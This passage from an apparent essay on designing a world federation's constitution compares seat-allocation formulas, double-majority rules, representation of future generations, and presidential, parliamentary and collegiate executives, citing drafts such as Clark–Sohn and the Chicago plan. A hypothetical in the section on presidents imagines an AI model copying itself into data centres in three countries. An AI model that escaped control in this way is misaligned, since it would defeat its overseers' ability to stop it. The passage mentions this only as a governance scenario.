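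The campaign recommends degressive proportionality instead, which means that a larger country gets more seats than a smaller one but fewer per inhabitant. The European Parliament works this way. Germany has 96 members, one for about 870,000 people, and Malta has six, one for about 95,000. The principle doesn't specify how quickly seats per inhabitant should fall as population grows, and drafters have made very different choices.

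### How existing drafts divide the seats

Clark and Sohn's 1960 scheme sorted countries into tiers by population. In an assembly of 568, the four most populous countries (China, India, the Soviet Union and the United States) would each have had 30 representatives. There would have been 15 for each of the next eight countries, six for each of the next 20, four for each of the next 30, two for each of the next 34, and one for each of the three smallest. The remaining 17 seats were for territories not yet independent. Clark and Sohn used only population because they thought any other factor would involve "uncertain and invidious distinctions". The people of each country would have elected its representatives, who would have voted as individuals and not on their governments' instructions, as Baratta explains in *The Clark-Sohn Plan*.

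Tiers are easy to understand, and they limit the voting power of the largest countries. But India would have no more seats than the United States, which has a quarter as many people, and a country's vote would jump whenever its population crossed a threshold. Lopez-Claros and colleagues update the scheme with thresholds at 300, 160, 70, 40, 20, 10 and 1 million people. Indonesia, with about 286 million, would have 2.6% of the votes. Once it passed 300 million, probably in the 2030s, it would have 5.3%. Any government close to a threshold would have a strong reason to inflate its census count.

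The Chicago committee's draft, by Hutchins and colleagues, combined population with regions. Voters would elect one delegate for every million people to a Federal Convention, which would meet for 30 days every three years. A state with between 100,000 and a million people would get one delegate, and a smaller state would vote with a neighbour. At today's population the Convention would have more than 8,000 members, including about 1,464 from India and one from Iceland.

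The Convention would elect a Council of 99 members to make the laws. The Convention's delegates would first divide into nine electoral colleges, one for each region of the world, and each college would nominate 27 candidates. The whole Convention would then elect nine candidates from each college's list, and the other 18 members from candidates put forward by organisations active in several regions.

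Under this procedure, American delegates could not pick their region's councillors alone. They would have to nominate some people whom delegates from India and Africa could support, which should favour candidates able to work with other regions. But voters would be represented very unequally. If no other country joined their regions, India would have one councillor for every 163 million people and the United States one for every 39 million. The regions also reflect the politics of 1948, with China, Korea and Japan sharing one college. The committee barred the first session on constitutional amendments from redrawing them.

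World Federalist Movement – Canada's *Constitution for the Federation of Earth* would create three houses. The House of Peoples would have 1,000 members representing districts of roughly equal population, about 8.2 million people each today, so India would have around 178 members and Iceland would share one with other countries. The House of Nations would give one seat to each country with fewer than 10 million people, two to those with 10 million to 100 million, and three to larger ones. A third house of 200 counsellors, whom universities and scientific academies would help to nominate, is meant to consider the good of all humanity. Ordinary laws would need a majority in both of the first two houses, so neither the seven most populous countries nor the many small ones could legislate alone.

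The British writer Nicholas Hagger's *Constitution for the United Federation of the World* uses tables to allocate 850 seats in a parliamentary assembly, 92 in a senate and 27 on a commission. A table lets every government see exactly what it would get before it signs, but it goes out of date. The UN expects Nigeria to grow from 238 million people to about 359 million by 2050, while Japan shrinks from 123 million to about 105 million. Correcting an old table would require the countries that had gained from it to vote away their own seats. The American constitution avoided this in the House of Representatives by listing each state's seats only for the first few years and requiring a census every ten years after that. A world census would need a rule on whom to count, especially if AI systems ever gained votes.

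Every American state has two senators, whatever its population. In 1790 the largest state had about 13 times as many people as the smallest. California now has about 70 times as many as Wyoming, but the constitution forbids taking away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. If a world federation offers small countries extra seats to persuade them to join, it will probably have to keep that arrangement for centuries.

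The Global Challenges Foundation's *A Renewed World Organization for the 21st Century* (2018) proposes a simpler formula. Every country would get two seats, and the rest would be allocated by population, up to a total of 800. With 193 countries, 386 seats would be divided equally among countries and 414 by population, or one for every 20 million people. India would have about 76 seats and Iceland two. A country's seats would rise gradually with its population instead of jumping at a threshold, and they could be updated after a new census without a new negotiation.

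### The square-root rule

In 1946 the British scientist Lionel Penrose asked how a union could give all its citizens the same chance of deciding an outcome, whichever country they live in. Suppose each country votes on a proposal, and its delegate to a world council then casts all the country's votes for the side that won the national vote. A citizen's vote changes the final result only if it decides the national result and her country's votes decide the council's.

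Penrose assumed that people vote as if they were tossing coins. In a country with 101 voters, a given voter is decisive when the other 100 split evenly, which happens about 8% of the time. In a country with 401 voters, the other 400 split evenly about 4% of the time. Quadrupling the number of voters therefore halves each person's chance of being decisive, so the chance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters. For a large number of voters *N*, it is about √(2/(π*N*)).

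If every inhabitant voted, an Icelander would have about a 1 in 790 chance of deciding their country's vote, and an Indian about 1 in 48,000. India has roughly 3,700 times as many people as Iceland, but an Indian's chance is only about 61 times smaller. To give both the same influence, India's vote must be 61 times as likely as Iceland's to decide the result in the council. In general, a country's power in the council has to be proportional to the square root of its population (Maaser and Napel 2007, *Equal Representation in Two-tier Voting Systems*).

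The table shows how 1,000 seats would be divided if five countries made up the whole federation, using the UN's population figures for 2025. The last column uses the square roots of the populations in millions, which are 38.3, 18.6, 14.6, 7.6 and 0.6 and add up to 79.7. India's share is 38.3 divided by 79.7, or 48%.

| Country | Population (millions) | Equal seats | Proportional seats | Square-root seats |
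|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,463.9 | 200 | 703 | 480 |
| United States | 347.3 | 200 | 167 | 234 |
| Brazil | 212.8 | 200 | 102 | 183 |
| Kenya | 57.5 | 200 | 28 | 95 |
| Iceland | 0.4 | 200 | 0 | 8 |

With proportional seats, India would win every vote alone and Iceland would be entitled to less than a fifth of a seat. Under the square-root column, which looks like a reasonable compromise, a country's power can still differ from its share of the seats. Suppose each country's members vote together and a law needs 501 votes. India can then win with the support of any one of the United States, Brazil and Kenya, and those three can defeat India only if they all vote together. Kenya therefore has as much power as the United States with less than half the seats, while Iceland has none, because its eight votes never change a result.

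Penrose's argument is about voting power, so a drafter who accepts it has to calculate how often each country would be decisive, and adjust the seats or the required majority. In a federation of nearly 200 countries, the mismatch between seats and power would be far smaller. It would also matter less if members voted by party or conviction rather than in national blocs, but then Penrose's model would not describe the legislature very well.

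The coin-tossing assumption is a bigger problem. Kirsch (2007), in *On Penrose's Square-root Law and Beyond*, notes that the law assumes voters decide independently of each other. Real voters follow the same news and belong to the same parties. In the 2016 British referendum on leaving the European Union, 33.6 million people cast valid votes. If they had been tossing coins, the typical margin would have been about 4,600 votes. The actual margin was nearly 1.3 million. When opinions cluster like this, a large country's majority is much larger than Penrose's model predicts, so fair weights are closer to proportional to population.

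Allocating seats by the square root of population is easier to defend as a compromise between equal and proportional seats, with no need for tiers, than as the only fair method. Even that argument may not persuade governments. Poland campaigned for square-root voting weights in the Council of the European Union in 2007, and the other members rejected them.

### Double majorities and blocking minorities

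The EU governments chose a double majority, which requires both a majority of countries and a majority of people. The Council, where national ministers vote on laws, can pass most laws only if at least 55% of the member states, currently 15 of 27, support them and those states contain at least 65% of the Union's population. States with more than 35% of the population can therefore block a law, but only if there are at least four of them.

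Germany, France and Italy have about 47% of the EU's population, and could block any law they disliked if not for the four-state condition. They need one more country to join them, but it can be as small as Malta. The 13 smallest members can also block a law, because only 14 are then left to support it, one fewer than it needs to pass. Together those 13 have less than a tenth of the EU's population.

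World Federalist Movement – Canada's *Binding UNGA Decisions Without Charter Amendment* (2017) suggests making certain UN General Assembly resolutions binding if two-thirds of the countries voting approve them and the approving countries contain about half of the world's people. With all 193 countries voting, a resolution would need 129 in favour. The seven most populous countries could block it, because the other countries have less than half of the world's people. Any 65 countries could also block it, and by Oughton's figure, the 65 smallest have less than 1% of the world's people, or at most 82 million.

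If a world federation used this rule, those 82 million could stop it from adding a new way of making pathogens to its list of hazards. A double majority makes bad laws hard to pass, but it also makes it easy to do nothing, which is dangerous when people are already using the new method.

The EU requires at least four countries to block a law, which stops a few large ones from doing so alone. The constitution could place a similar limit on small countries by letting opponents block a law by their number only if they also contain, say, 5% of the world's people. The 65 smallest countries would then need larger allies. The population threshold needs equal care. If the federation copied the EU's 65%, India and China together would have almost exactly enough people to block a law, and any two other countries would bring them to the required four.

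### Votes for wealth or for dangerous technology

Formulas based on population offer little to some of the countries whose consent the federation most needs. With proportional seats, the United States would have about 4% of the votes and Russia less than 2%, and both would give up their veto in the UN Security Council. Giving countries votes for their wealth is an old way of attracting such countries. William Penn proposed it for a European parliament in 1693, as Ayusawa recounts in *World Peace Through World Law*.

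*A Constitution for a Federal World Government* (Schwartzberg, 2018), first drafted in 1955, would divide 1,000 votes among countries, half according to population and half according to ability to pay taxes to the federation. Each country would get at least one vote of each kind. A country that failed to pay in full for two years running would lose votes in proportion to its debt, unless the legislature judged that the failure was beyond the country's control.

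The American geographer Schwartzberg later devised another formula for the General Assembly, and Lopez-Claros and colleagues updated it. A country's weight is the average of its share of the world's population, its share of the world's economy, and an equal share of 1/193 that every member gets. On their figures, mostly from 2017, India's weight is (17.9 + 5.4 + 0.5)/3, or 7.9%. China's is 12.0%. The United States has 8.3%, nearly twice its share of the world's population.

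There is some evidence that powerful countries care whether votes reflect wealth. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank have used weighted votes since the 1940s. Lopez-Claros and colleagues describe how the larger countries took their economic concerns to those two institutions, where they had more influence than in the UN's economic council, which gives each member one vote. If a federation ignored wealth when dividing votes, the major powers could similarly settle AI policy somewhere else.

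But under the three-part formula, each American would count for more than four Indians. Lopez-Claros and colleagues acknowledge the objection that it is "fundamentally unjust" to give the rich a bigger voice because they have more money. They also worry that governments could gain votes by putting growth above everything else. They support the formula as a transitional arrangement, though nothing in their draft amendment makes it expire. Given the experience of the American Senate, a drafter should write an expiry date into the text. Counting wealth would not win over every major power either, since Russia would have only 1.7% of the votes, less than Indonesia or Brazil.

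A drafter could also give extra votes to countries that hold nuclear weapons or large amounts of AI compute (the hardware and processing used to train and run AI systems). The International Atomic Energy Agency does something similar, reserving places on its board for the members most advanced in atomic technology. The countries with the most weapons or compute to give up would gain the most influence over how all members did so. If two dangerous countries outside the federation can account for more than half of the remaining risk, bringing them in may seem worth a few extra votes.

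Votes based on AI compute or nuclear warheads would reward countries for acquiring what the federation exists to control. Suppose that a tenth of all votes followed each country's share of the world's AI compute. A country that raised its share from 20% to 40% would gain two percentage points of the vote, more than Russia's total weight in the three-part formula. Similarly, a country that scrapped its nuclear warheads would lose votes. The constitution could prevent this by basing the extra votes on holdings at a date before negotiations began and phasing them out over 15 years. Even so, the United States and China would have the most say over the rules for their own laboratories in the years when those rules mattered most. Offering such countries guaranteed seats on the committee that designs inspections seems better, because they could help make the rules workable without being able to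 vote them down.

### Seats for people not yet born

Human extinction would also prevent future generations from existing, and no formula based on today's population gives them any weight. In 2014 the American philosopher Stephen Gardiner called for a global constitutional convention to address this problem. He argues that each generation can enjoy benefits such as cheap energy and leave the harms to its successors, who can neither vote nor bargain with it. The next generation faces the same temptation, so the damage accumulates. Gardiner thinks existing institutions were not built to resist this temptation, and he wants the convention to work out which new ones could. Seats in a legislature are only one possibility.

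It is hard to say how many seats future people should have. At about 130 million births a year, the people born over the next 65 years will outnumber everyone alive today. If future people had seats in proportion to their numbers, the representatives of living voters would be a minority in parliament, and any smaller number of seats would be a political choice.

A more serious objection is that the people these representatives speak for could not hold them to account. Kenyan voters can replace members who neglect them, but unborn people cannot, so their representatives would in practice answer to whoever appointed them. Representatives who sincerely cared about future people could also vote in opposite ways, and those people could not correct them. Asked to approve a very large AI training run, one representative might refuse because the model could cause extinction, while another might agree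 because it could help to cure diseases for every later generation.

Offices of this kind have also been easy to remove. In 2001 Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations, who could ask for time to examine bills. It appointed no successor when his term ended in 2006. Hungary had a separate commissioner from 2008 but folded the post into a general ombudsman's office in 2012. The Welsh commissioner, in place since 2016, can advise and review public bodies but cannot overrule them. Three cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that a legislature will not tolerate such an office for long if it obstructs current business, unless the constitution protects it.

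The Global Challenges Foundation proposes giving children and young people delegates who could speak but not vote. Young people are not future generations, but they will live with the results longer than anyone else now alive, and they will be able to say later whether their delegates served them well.

A federation concerned with survival may do better to give representatives of future people a power to delay decisions than to give them votes. A panel of citizens, chosen by lot for a single year, could require the legislature to wait 90 days and vote again before relaxing a ban on a listed hazard. The panel could not delay a decision to make a ban stricter. Future people still could not hold the panel to account, but if it misjudged their interests, the mistake would delay the decision by only 90 days, and the elected members would still have the final say.

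## A presidential executive

Once the legislature bans a method of making pathogens, somebody has to send inspectors, appoint the officials who license laboratories, and decide what to do when a member government refuses to cooperate. A presidential executive gives these jobs to a head of government who serves a fixed term and whom the legislature cannot dismiss by a vote of no confidence. The United States, Brazil, Nigeria and Indonesia have presidential executives. Their legislatures can remove a president only for serious wrongdoing or incapacity, so a president who is just unpopular or mistaken stays until the term ends.

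### The President in the Chicago draft

Under the Chicago committee's draft, by Hutchins and colleagues, voters would elect a Federal Convention, which would then elect the world President. Each of the Convention's nine regional colleges would nominate up to three candidates from anywhere in the world. The whole Convention would pick three finalists from these nominees by secret ballot and then elect one of them by a two-thirds majority. If three ballots produced no winner, the Convention would drop the weakest finalist and choose between the other two by a simple majority.

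A bare majority of delegates could get around the two-thirds requirement by waiting out the first three ballots. The same majority might also control the shortlist of finalists. The draft prescribes proportional voting for the Council but not for the shortlist, so if each delegate could vote for three names, the majority could fill all three places. Successive Presidents could not come from the same region, but two regions could still take turns holding the office.

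The President would serve a single six-year term. Because the Convention would choose a new Council every three years, each President would work with two Councils, and the second might be hostile. The President could propose laws and could veto any law within 30 days of its passage. Overriding the veto would require the votes of two-thirds of the Council (66 of 99 members) and a majority of the Grand Tribunal, a court of 60 justices, within 60 days of the veto. The US Congress can override a veto without the consent of judges. If the Council banned a dangerous way of making DNA, for example, a President with the support of 34 councillors could stop the ban, and even a President whose veto was overridden could delay it for up to three months.

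The President would also be Chief Justice and would appoint the other justices. Twelve of the 60 would retire every three years, so a President would normally appoint 24 in one term. The Council could reject an appointment only by a two-thirds vote, and the President could overrule the rejection with the support of two-thirds of the sitting justices. The committee denied the first President the power to overrule rejections and let the Council override that President's vetoes without the Tribunal, but the first President would appoint all 60 justices.

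These appointments matter most when people want to remove a President. A President can be removed for treason to the constitution, usurpation of power, felony or permanent mental incapacity. Three-quarters of the Council and three-quarters of the Grand Tribunal must agree, and the Supreme Court, a smaller body drawn mostly from the Tribunal, must confirm that the procedure was lawful. Sixteen Tribunal justices could therefore save a President who had appointed as many as 24 of the Tribunal's members. The draft bars Presidents from judging their own cases but lets the judges they appointed do so. A drafter who copies the rest of this design should have someone other than the President appoint judges.

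If a President died, resigned or lost office, the Chairman of the Council would act as President until the next Convention, which could be almost three years away. A majority of the Council would in effect have chosen the head of the world government. The draft has no rule for a President who is unconscious for two weeks. Removal requires permanent damage to the mind, and the deputy the President may appoint can take over only judicial duties. The American constitution lacked a clear procedure for this until 1967, when an amendment let the vice president take over temporarily. A federation that may have only hours to respond to an attack needs such a procedure from the start. It also needs several named successors who live on different continents, in case one attack kills both the President and the Chairman.

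### The Chancellor and the Tribune of the People

The Chicago draft also has a Chancellor, whom the President appoints. The Chancellor would choose the Cabinet with the President's approval and speak for the President in the Council. The President could dismiss the Chancellor and the Cabinet. The Council could also dismiss them, but only if at least 50 councillors voted against them twice, at least three months apart.

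This adds a parliamentary element to what is still mainly a presidential system. The Council could remove the Chancellor but would have no vote on the replacement, and the President could appoint someone with the same policies the next day. Councillors determined to change policy could remove one Chancellor after another, about one every three months, until the President chose someone they could accept. But the President holds the executive power, and no vote of confidence can remove the President.

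Political scientists call a system president-parliamentary when the president and the assembly can each dismiss the government. Germany had one between the world wars, and its ministers often could not satisfy both. Shugart and Carey, in *Presidents and Assemblies*, conclude that some forms of presidential government are more likely than others to produce conflict between the president and the assembly, so a drafter who wants a president still has to choose carefully among them. The three-month wait in the Chicago draft would at least prevent a government from falling within a week.

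Another way to mix the systems is to have voters directly elect a president who does not run the government. europeanconstitution.eu's *Some questions, some answers* describes a proposal for a European federation in which a prime minister from the parliament would govern and the elected president would stand above party politics. Austria has roughly this system. A world president of this kind could speak for humanity with little risk to its freedom, but would not decide how to respond to a runaway AI model.

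The Chicago committee tried to balance its powerful President with a Tribune of the People, who would defend the rights of individuals and minorities against the world government and its members. The Tribune could take cases to the Grand Tribunal and compel the Supreme Court to review its decisions. The Convention would elect the Tribune for three years, giving the office to the candidate who came second. Candidates for President and people from the President's region could not stand for Tribune.

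Making the runner-up Tribune is meant to let a minority choose its own defender, but a disciplined majority could defeat the rule. Suppose 5,000 delegates support the government and 3,000 oppose it. If all the government's supporters vote for one candidate, the opposition's candidate comes second and becomes Tribune. But if they split evenly between two candidates, the opposition's candidate comes first with 3,000 votes to 2,500 for each of the others, and a supporter of the government becomes Tribune. A drafter could avoid this by letting only the delegates who voted against the President choose the Tribune, but then their votes would no longer be secret.

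### Czarnecki's temporary government

Tony Czarnecki wants a government that can act much faster than existing ones. London Futurists, a discussion group that hosted a webinar with him in May 2026, summarises his current plan, Civil Stewardship Democracy, as an emergency arrangement with enough democracy for people to accept it and some filter to ensure competence. It would last only until humanity could live safely alongside a benevolent superintelligence. He suggests that party politics may be too polarised and short-sighted to select humanity's trustees. Neither this summary nor the Federal Trust notice of 2019 includes a design for the executive, so it is unclear from them whether a president, a cabinet or a council would lead his federation.

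Screening candidates would matter under any of these options. In Iran, an unelected council decides who may run for president, and in 2024 it approved six of 80 applicants. A world body that judged candidates' competence could similarly decide an election before anyone voted. Fixed qualifications that a court can check, such as having served in a national or federal office, would reduce this risk, but they would also favour established politicians.

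Czarnecki's time limit has a different weakness. The temporary government would end only when somebody declares superintelligence safe, and its own leaders may be the ones who decide that. They would find it harder to move a calendar date.

### The case for one president

Supporters of a single president argue first that the public can more easily hold one person accountable. Alexander Hamilton argued in 1788 that when several people share executive power, they can blame each other for a mistake, and the public cannot tell whom to punish. If federal officials let a dangerous laboratory keep its licence, a president could not claim that a coalition partner had insisted on it. This argument is weaker for the Chicago draft, which barred a President from standing again, so voters could not punish one at the next election.

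A president can also decide quickly. Suppose an AI model has copied itself into data centres in three countries, and the only sure way to stop it is to disconnect them all, which would also cut off the hospitals and banks that depend on them. One person with good advisers can weigh those harms in minutes, while a cabinet would first have to meet and agree. But most urgent decisions would not need a president. For example, the sample clause on AI training lets an inspector halt a suspicious run on the spot. The federation would need a president to decide quickly only when stopping one harm causes another and no rule written in advance fits the case.

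A fixed term makes it easier for a president to make decisions that are right but unpopular. A president could close a profitable laboratory in a powerful country without losing office over it, whereas a prime minister who needed that country's legislators for a majority might not dare. The fixed term also gives national governments and companies the same person to deal with for several years.

Direct election would give the president a mandate from voters worldwide, which no politician has ever had. If a government refused to let inspectors in, the president could point out that its own citizens had voted in the election. Voters would also know who they were putting in charge, while in a multiparty parliament they might have to wait for party leaders to negotiate a coalition.

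### Linz's objections

The Spanish political scientist Juan Linz made the best-known argument against presidents in 1990. He pointed out that voters in a presidential system elect both the president and the legislature, so both can claim to speak for the people. When they disagree, no democratic principle settles which is right. Suppose a world president licenses a training run that promises new medicines, and the legislature votes to forbid it. Each can say that billions of people gave them the authority to decide. A court can rule on the law, but if neither side accepts the ruling, the result may depend on whom the armed forces obey.

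Linz also objected to the fixed term, which supporters value. A president elected to deal with one problem may be the wrong person for the next, and the legislature cannot replace a president who is incompetent but has committed no crime. A ban on re-election also forces out good presidents. A rigid term does more harm when circumstances change faster. A president elected for six years when the main worry was engineered viruses might spend most of the term on AI, a subject voters had not judged them on.

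His third objection was that a presidency cannot be shared, so the winner gets all of its power. In 1970 Salvador Allende became president of Chile after winning under 37% of the vote, about one percentage point ahead of his nearest rival. He was entitled to a full term and control of the whole executive, though most voters had wanted someone else. Three years later the army overthrew him. In a world election, entire continents could lose and might have to wait decades for a president of their own.

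Orentlicher argues in *Political Dysfunction and the Election of Donald Trump* that a single US presidency feeds polarisation, because the parties fight so hard over one office, and that one person deciding alone is more likely to make a bad choice. He proposes having two presidents from different parties. His second point is relevant to the argument from speed, because a quick mistake about a data centre or a missile may be worse than a slow decision.

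The powers of a president can also grow without any change to the constitution. LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, attributes the long expansion of American presidential power partly to technology in a blog post. Abraham Lincoln, for example, used the telegraph to take closer command of his armies during the Civil War. AI could increase a world president's power much more. Until now, rulers have needed thousands of officials to carry out their orders, and some officials have refused illegal ones. A president with capable AI agents would need fewer officials, so drafters may no longer be able to rely on officials' consciences as a check.

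### How long presidential democracies last

Adam Przeworski and three colleagues estimated that, between 1950 and 1990, dictatorships replaced about one in 20 presidential democracies each year and about one in 70 parliamentary ones. These rates imply expected lifespans of about 20 and 70 years. If the same rates applied to a world federation and stayed constant, a presidential federation would have about an 8% chance of lasting through a 50-year transition period (0.95^50), and a parliamentary one about 49%.

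Over those four decades, no democracy fell in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. Income explains part of the pattern of breakdown, but not the gap between presidential and parliamentary democracies, because presidential ones were more fragile at similar levels of income.

José Antonio Cheibub, one of the four researchers, later argued that presidential constitutions were not to blame for these collapses. Latin American countries adopted such constitutions in the nineteenth century and mostly kept them, and many of those countries also had armies that repeatedly seized power. An army that has governed before is more likely to do so again, whatever the constitution. When Cheibub accounted for whether a democracy had followed a military or a civilian dictatorship, the difference in collapse rates between presidential and parliamentary systems largely disappeared. He also found that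 democracies were no more likely to collapse when the president lacked a majority in the legislature, which is where Linz's theory predicts the most trouble.

Cheibub's reply shows that the raw figures greatly overstate the danger of a presidency. It does not establish that presidencies are safe, because countries did not choose their constitutions at random, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they can measure. The countries differed greatly. As Carey describes in *Presidential versus Parliamentary Government*, the democracies that appeared in the late twentieth century included countries trying democracy for the first time, others returning to it after authoritarian rule, and newly independent states.

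Elected leaders who weaken courts and the press now seem to threaten democracy more often than generals do. Feltis (2026) argues in *Beyond the presidency* that parliamentary democracies have withstood populist leaders much better than presidential ones. But Hungary has a parliamentary system, and Viktor Orbán's party rewrote its constitution within two years of winning power in 2010. He met little resistance because his party controlled both the government and the two-thirds of parliament needed to change the constitution. A world president whose party dominated the legislature would have the same opportunity.

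The national figures are a poor basis for predicting how long a world federation would last. Most of the breakdowns between 1950 and 1990 happened in single countries with their own armies, often with encouragement from one side in the Cold War. A federation would have forces from many countries and no foreign power to encourage a coup. Linz's point about rival mandates applies better to a federation, because it depends only on two bodies being elected separately.

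The national data also cannot be used to estimate how much worse it would be if a constitution failed and no other country were left to oppose the resulting dictatorship. A drafter might reasonably accept a small risk of breakdown in a national constitution but reject the same risk in a world constitution.

### Electing one president for the whole world

A direct vote, in which everyone votes and the candidate with the most votes wins, is the easiest method to explain, but it would be an enormous undertaking. India's 2024 general election, the largest in history, took six weeks and had about 970 million registered voters. The world has about six times that many adults.

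The bigger difficulty is that a direct vote combines honest counts from some countries with fraudulent counts from others. Suppose a dictator rules a country with 100 million adults and reports a turnout of 98%, with 98% for one candidate. That candidate leads there by 94 million votes. In an honest country of the same size, with a turnout of 60% and a result of 55% to 45%, the winner leads by only 6 million. It would take 16 such countries to cancel one fraudulent result. To prevent this, federal officials would have to run the polling stations, including in countries whose governments had never allowed a free election.

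The voting rules can decide who wins even when the votes are counted honestly. In this invented example, a billion people in five regions vote for three candidates.

| Region | Votes (millions) | Amari | Bell | Costa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 300 | 10 | 90 |
| 2 | 200 | 20 | 95 | 85 |
| 3 | 150 | 15 | 70 | 65 |
| 4 | 150 | 15 | 70 | 65 |
| 5 | 100 | 10 | 48 | 42 |
| Total | 1,000 | 360 | 293 | 347 |

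Amari wins a direct vote with 36%, although five-sixths of those votes come from one region. If each region instead has one vote and gives it to its leading candidate, Bell wins by four to one despite coming last overall. The American electoral college produced a similar result in 2000 and 2016, when the candidate with fewer popular votes became president. Regional voting also gives great influence to whoever draws the boundaries. If the drafters had divided region 1 into five smaller regions with the same opinions, Amari would have led in five regions out of nine.

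Costa wins if voters rank the candidates. Nobody has a majority of first choices, so officials eliminate Bell, who has the fewest, and pass each of Bell's votes to that voter's second choice. If 243 million of them go to Costa and 50 million to Amari, Costa beats Amari by 590 million to 410 million. Ranking helps a candidate whom many people find acceptable, but it does not guarantee that the winner has support in every region. If region 1 had more voters, Amari could have won a majority with almost no support in the other four.

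Nigeria has a rule against this, which it adopted in the 1970s after a civil war between its regions. To win outright, a presidential candidate needs the most votes nationally and at least a quarter of the votes in two-thirds of the states. Candidates therefore have to campaign outside their home regions and find allies there. The wording led to a dispute in the first election under the rule, in 1979, because Nigeria had 19 states and two-thirds of 19 is 12⅔. Shehu Shagari had reached a quarter of the vote in 12 states and about a fifth in another. The Supreme Court ruled that this was enough, and he became president. A world constitution should state the number of regions instead of a fraction.

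Suppose the five invented regions used Nigeria's rule and required a quarter of the vote in four of them. Amari has the most votes but reaches a quarter in only one region, so nobody wins outright. Nigeria then holds a run-off between the candidate with the most votes and the rival who led in the most states. Amari would therefore face Bell, and Costa would be eliminated despite being the only candidate with substantial support in all five regions. If Costa's supporters in region 1 turn to Amari and the rest turn to Bell, Bell wins by 550 million votes to 450 million and satisfies the rule, with far more than a quarter of the vote in four regions. Bell would become president with the support of 2.5% of voters in region 1, where 40% of all voters live.

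A spread rule for the world should therefore set a lower threshold but apply it in every region. If the winner needed at least a fifth of first choices in each of the five regions, only Costa would qualify, with 22.5% in region 1 and over 40% elsewhere. But one region could then block every candidate. If 85% of the voters in region 5 chose a local candidate, none of the others could reach a fifth there, and a tenth of the world's voters would have prevented the election of a president.

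Counting both first and second choices towards the threshold would make such a block much harder, because voters could support a local candidate and still help another one qualify. The constitution also needs a rule for when nobody qualifies. The winner of the ranked count could take office for two years instead of six, before a new election. That would fill the office at once and give the temporary president a strong reason to win over the regions that had held back their support.

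Voters could not sensibly rank hundreds of candidates, so somebody would have to shorten the list. The Chicago draft's nine colleges could do this by each nominating one candidate from outside their own region. Voters worldwide would then choose among at most nine candidates, each of whom had already won the support of politicians from another region.

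## Parliamentary and collegiate executives

The federation could avoid a worldwide presidential election by letting its legislature choose the executive. In a parliamentary executive, the government holds office only while the legislature supports it. In a collegiate executive, a small council of equals shares executive power. A constitution can combine the two or adopt only one. Switzerland's executive is collegiate but not parliamentary, since the parliament that elects the council cannot dismiss it mid-term.

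A system is largely parliamentary if the legislature can remove the government for political reasons, and not only for crimes. This is the usual test, according to the OECD's *Constitutions in OECD Countries*.

### From an election to a government

In a parliamentary system, voters elect only the legislature. Parties that together hold a majority then form a coalition by agreeing on a programme and sharing out the ministries, and the legislature approves a prime minister and cabinet. If the government loses its majority, the legislature can dismiss it by a vote of no confidence. Either another coalition then takes over or voters elect a new legislature. According to the OECD, governments in such systems usually control what the legislature votes on, because losing an important vote, such as one on the budget, could force them from office.

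Every step depends on parties, but there are no world parties. A vote for a Kenyan candidate can affect who governs the world only if that candidate has allies elsewhere with similar aims. International alliances of socialist and liberal parties exist, but few voters have heard of them.

Without world parties, anyone trying to form a government would have to bargain with national delegations. Under the Global Challenges Foundation's formula for 800 seats, a government would need 401 votes. That would take about 35 delegations even if the most populous countries all joined, and India or China could bring the government down by leaving. With five world parties, three party leaders might be able to agree on a government in a few weeks.

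The European Parliament shows how such parties might begin. Its members belong to national parties but sit in political groups, and a group needs at least 23 members from at least a quarter of the EU's countries. A world legislature could likewise reserve staff, money and committee chairs for groups with members from several regions.

But the European groups developed among countries with free elections. A one-party state's delegates would take orders from their government, so they could not promise a coalition anything that government had not approved. The government could also trade their support in a confidence vote for lenient inspections at home. A secret ballot would give such delegates some freedom, as it does when Germany's parliament elects a chancellor, but it would also hide from voters how their representatives had voted.

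### Clark and Sohn's Executive Council

Clark and Sohn wanted to abolish the UN Security Council and its veto. Baratta explains that they proposed an Executive Council instead, to carry out the laws that an elected General Assembly made. *UN Executive Council*, a chapter from the same book as Lopez-Claros and colleagues' voting formula, describes a version with 24 members, all chosen by the Assembly. The three most populous countries would always have a seat. The next 16 most populous would take turns, eight at a time, for four years. The Assembly would choose the other 13 members from the remaining countries, also for four years.

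Today India, China and the United States would have the permanent seats. Russia would be among the next 16, so it would be absent about half the time. Britain and France, which both have nuclear weapons, would fall just outside that group and would compete with 172 other countries for the last 13 seats. If those seats rotated evenly, each country would serve four years in every 54.

Clark and Sohn meant the Council to depend on the Assembly's confidence, as a cabinet depends on a parliament's. The permanent places would limit the effect of dismissal, because if the Assembly objected to China's policy, it could replace the Chinese councillor only with another from China.

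The chapter's own proposal keeps 24 seats but weights the votes by Lopez-Claros and colleagues' formula. The United States, China, India, Russia and the European Union would have one seat each, and groups of neighbouring countries would share the other 19. Important decisions would need two-thirds of the total voting weight. The EU, with 14.4%, could block a decision if both China and the United States joined it, but no two of the three would have enough votes.

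Six South American countries, for example, might share a seat and take two-year turns in it. If they disagreed, the country holding the seat would decide how to vote, so a delegate from Uruguay could cast Argentina's vote against Argentina's wishes.

### The Earth Constitution's Presidium

The Constitution for the Federation of Earth puts a Presidium of five at the head of the executive, with one member from each of five continental divisions. The Presidium decides by majority. Its presidency rotates among the members each year, and the other four serve as vice-presidents. The House of Counsellors nominates two to three times as many candidates as there are places, and all three houses of the World Parliament elect the Presidium together. Members serve five-year terms, with no more than two in a row.

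The Presidium then nominates candidates for a Cabinet of 20 to 30 ministers, and the three houses elect them. Ministers must be members of the World Parliament, with no more than two from any country, and each runs a department or agency. According to World Federalist Movement – Canada, the executive must carry out the budget parliament gives it and has no veto over laws and no police powers. A separate enforcement system commands the police.

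A member of the Presidium, which the constitution's supporters have already set up, calls this model parliamentary and writes in TRANSCEND Media Service's *Bypass the Failed UN Security Council* that there is "no president of the world". The constitution does have a president, but the office is weak and changes hands every year. It is also doubtful that the model is parliamentary. The text that Countercurrents published lets parliament remove members of the executive "for cause", by an absolute majority of all members, not just those voting. That would take about 750 of the roughly 1,500 votes in the three houses.

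"For cause" normally means misconduct or neglect of duty. If a Presidium honestly believed that a dangerous AI system was harmless, its members could argue that parliament had no grounds to remove them, and they might serve out their five-year terms. By the OECD's test, such a Presidium is closer to a presidency shared among five people. A drafter who wants a parliamentary executive should leave out "for cause".

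### The case for letting the legislature choose

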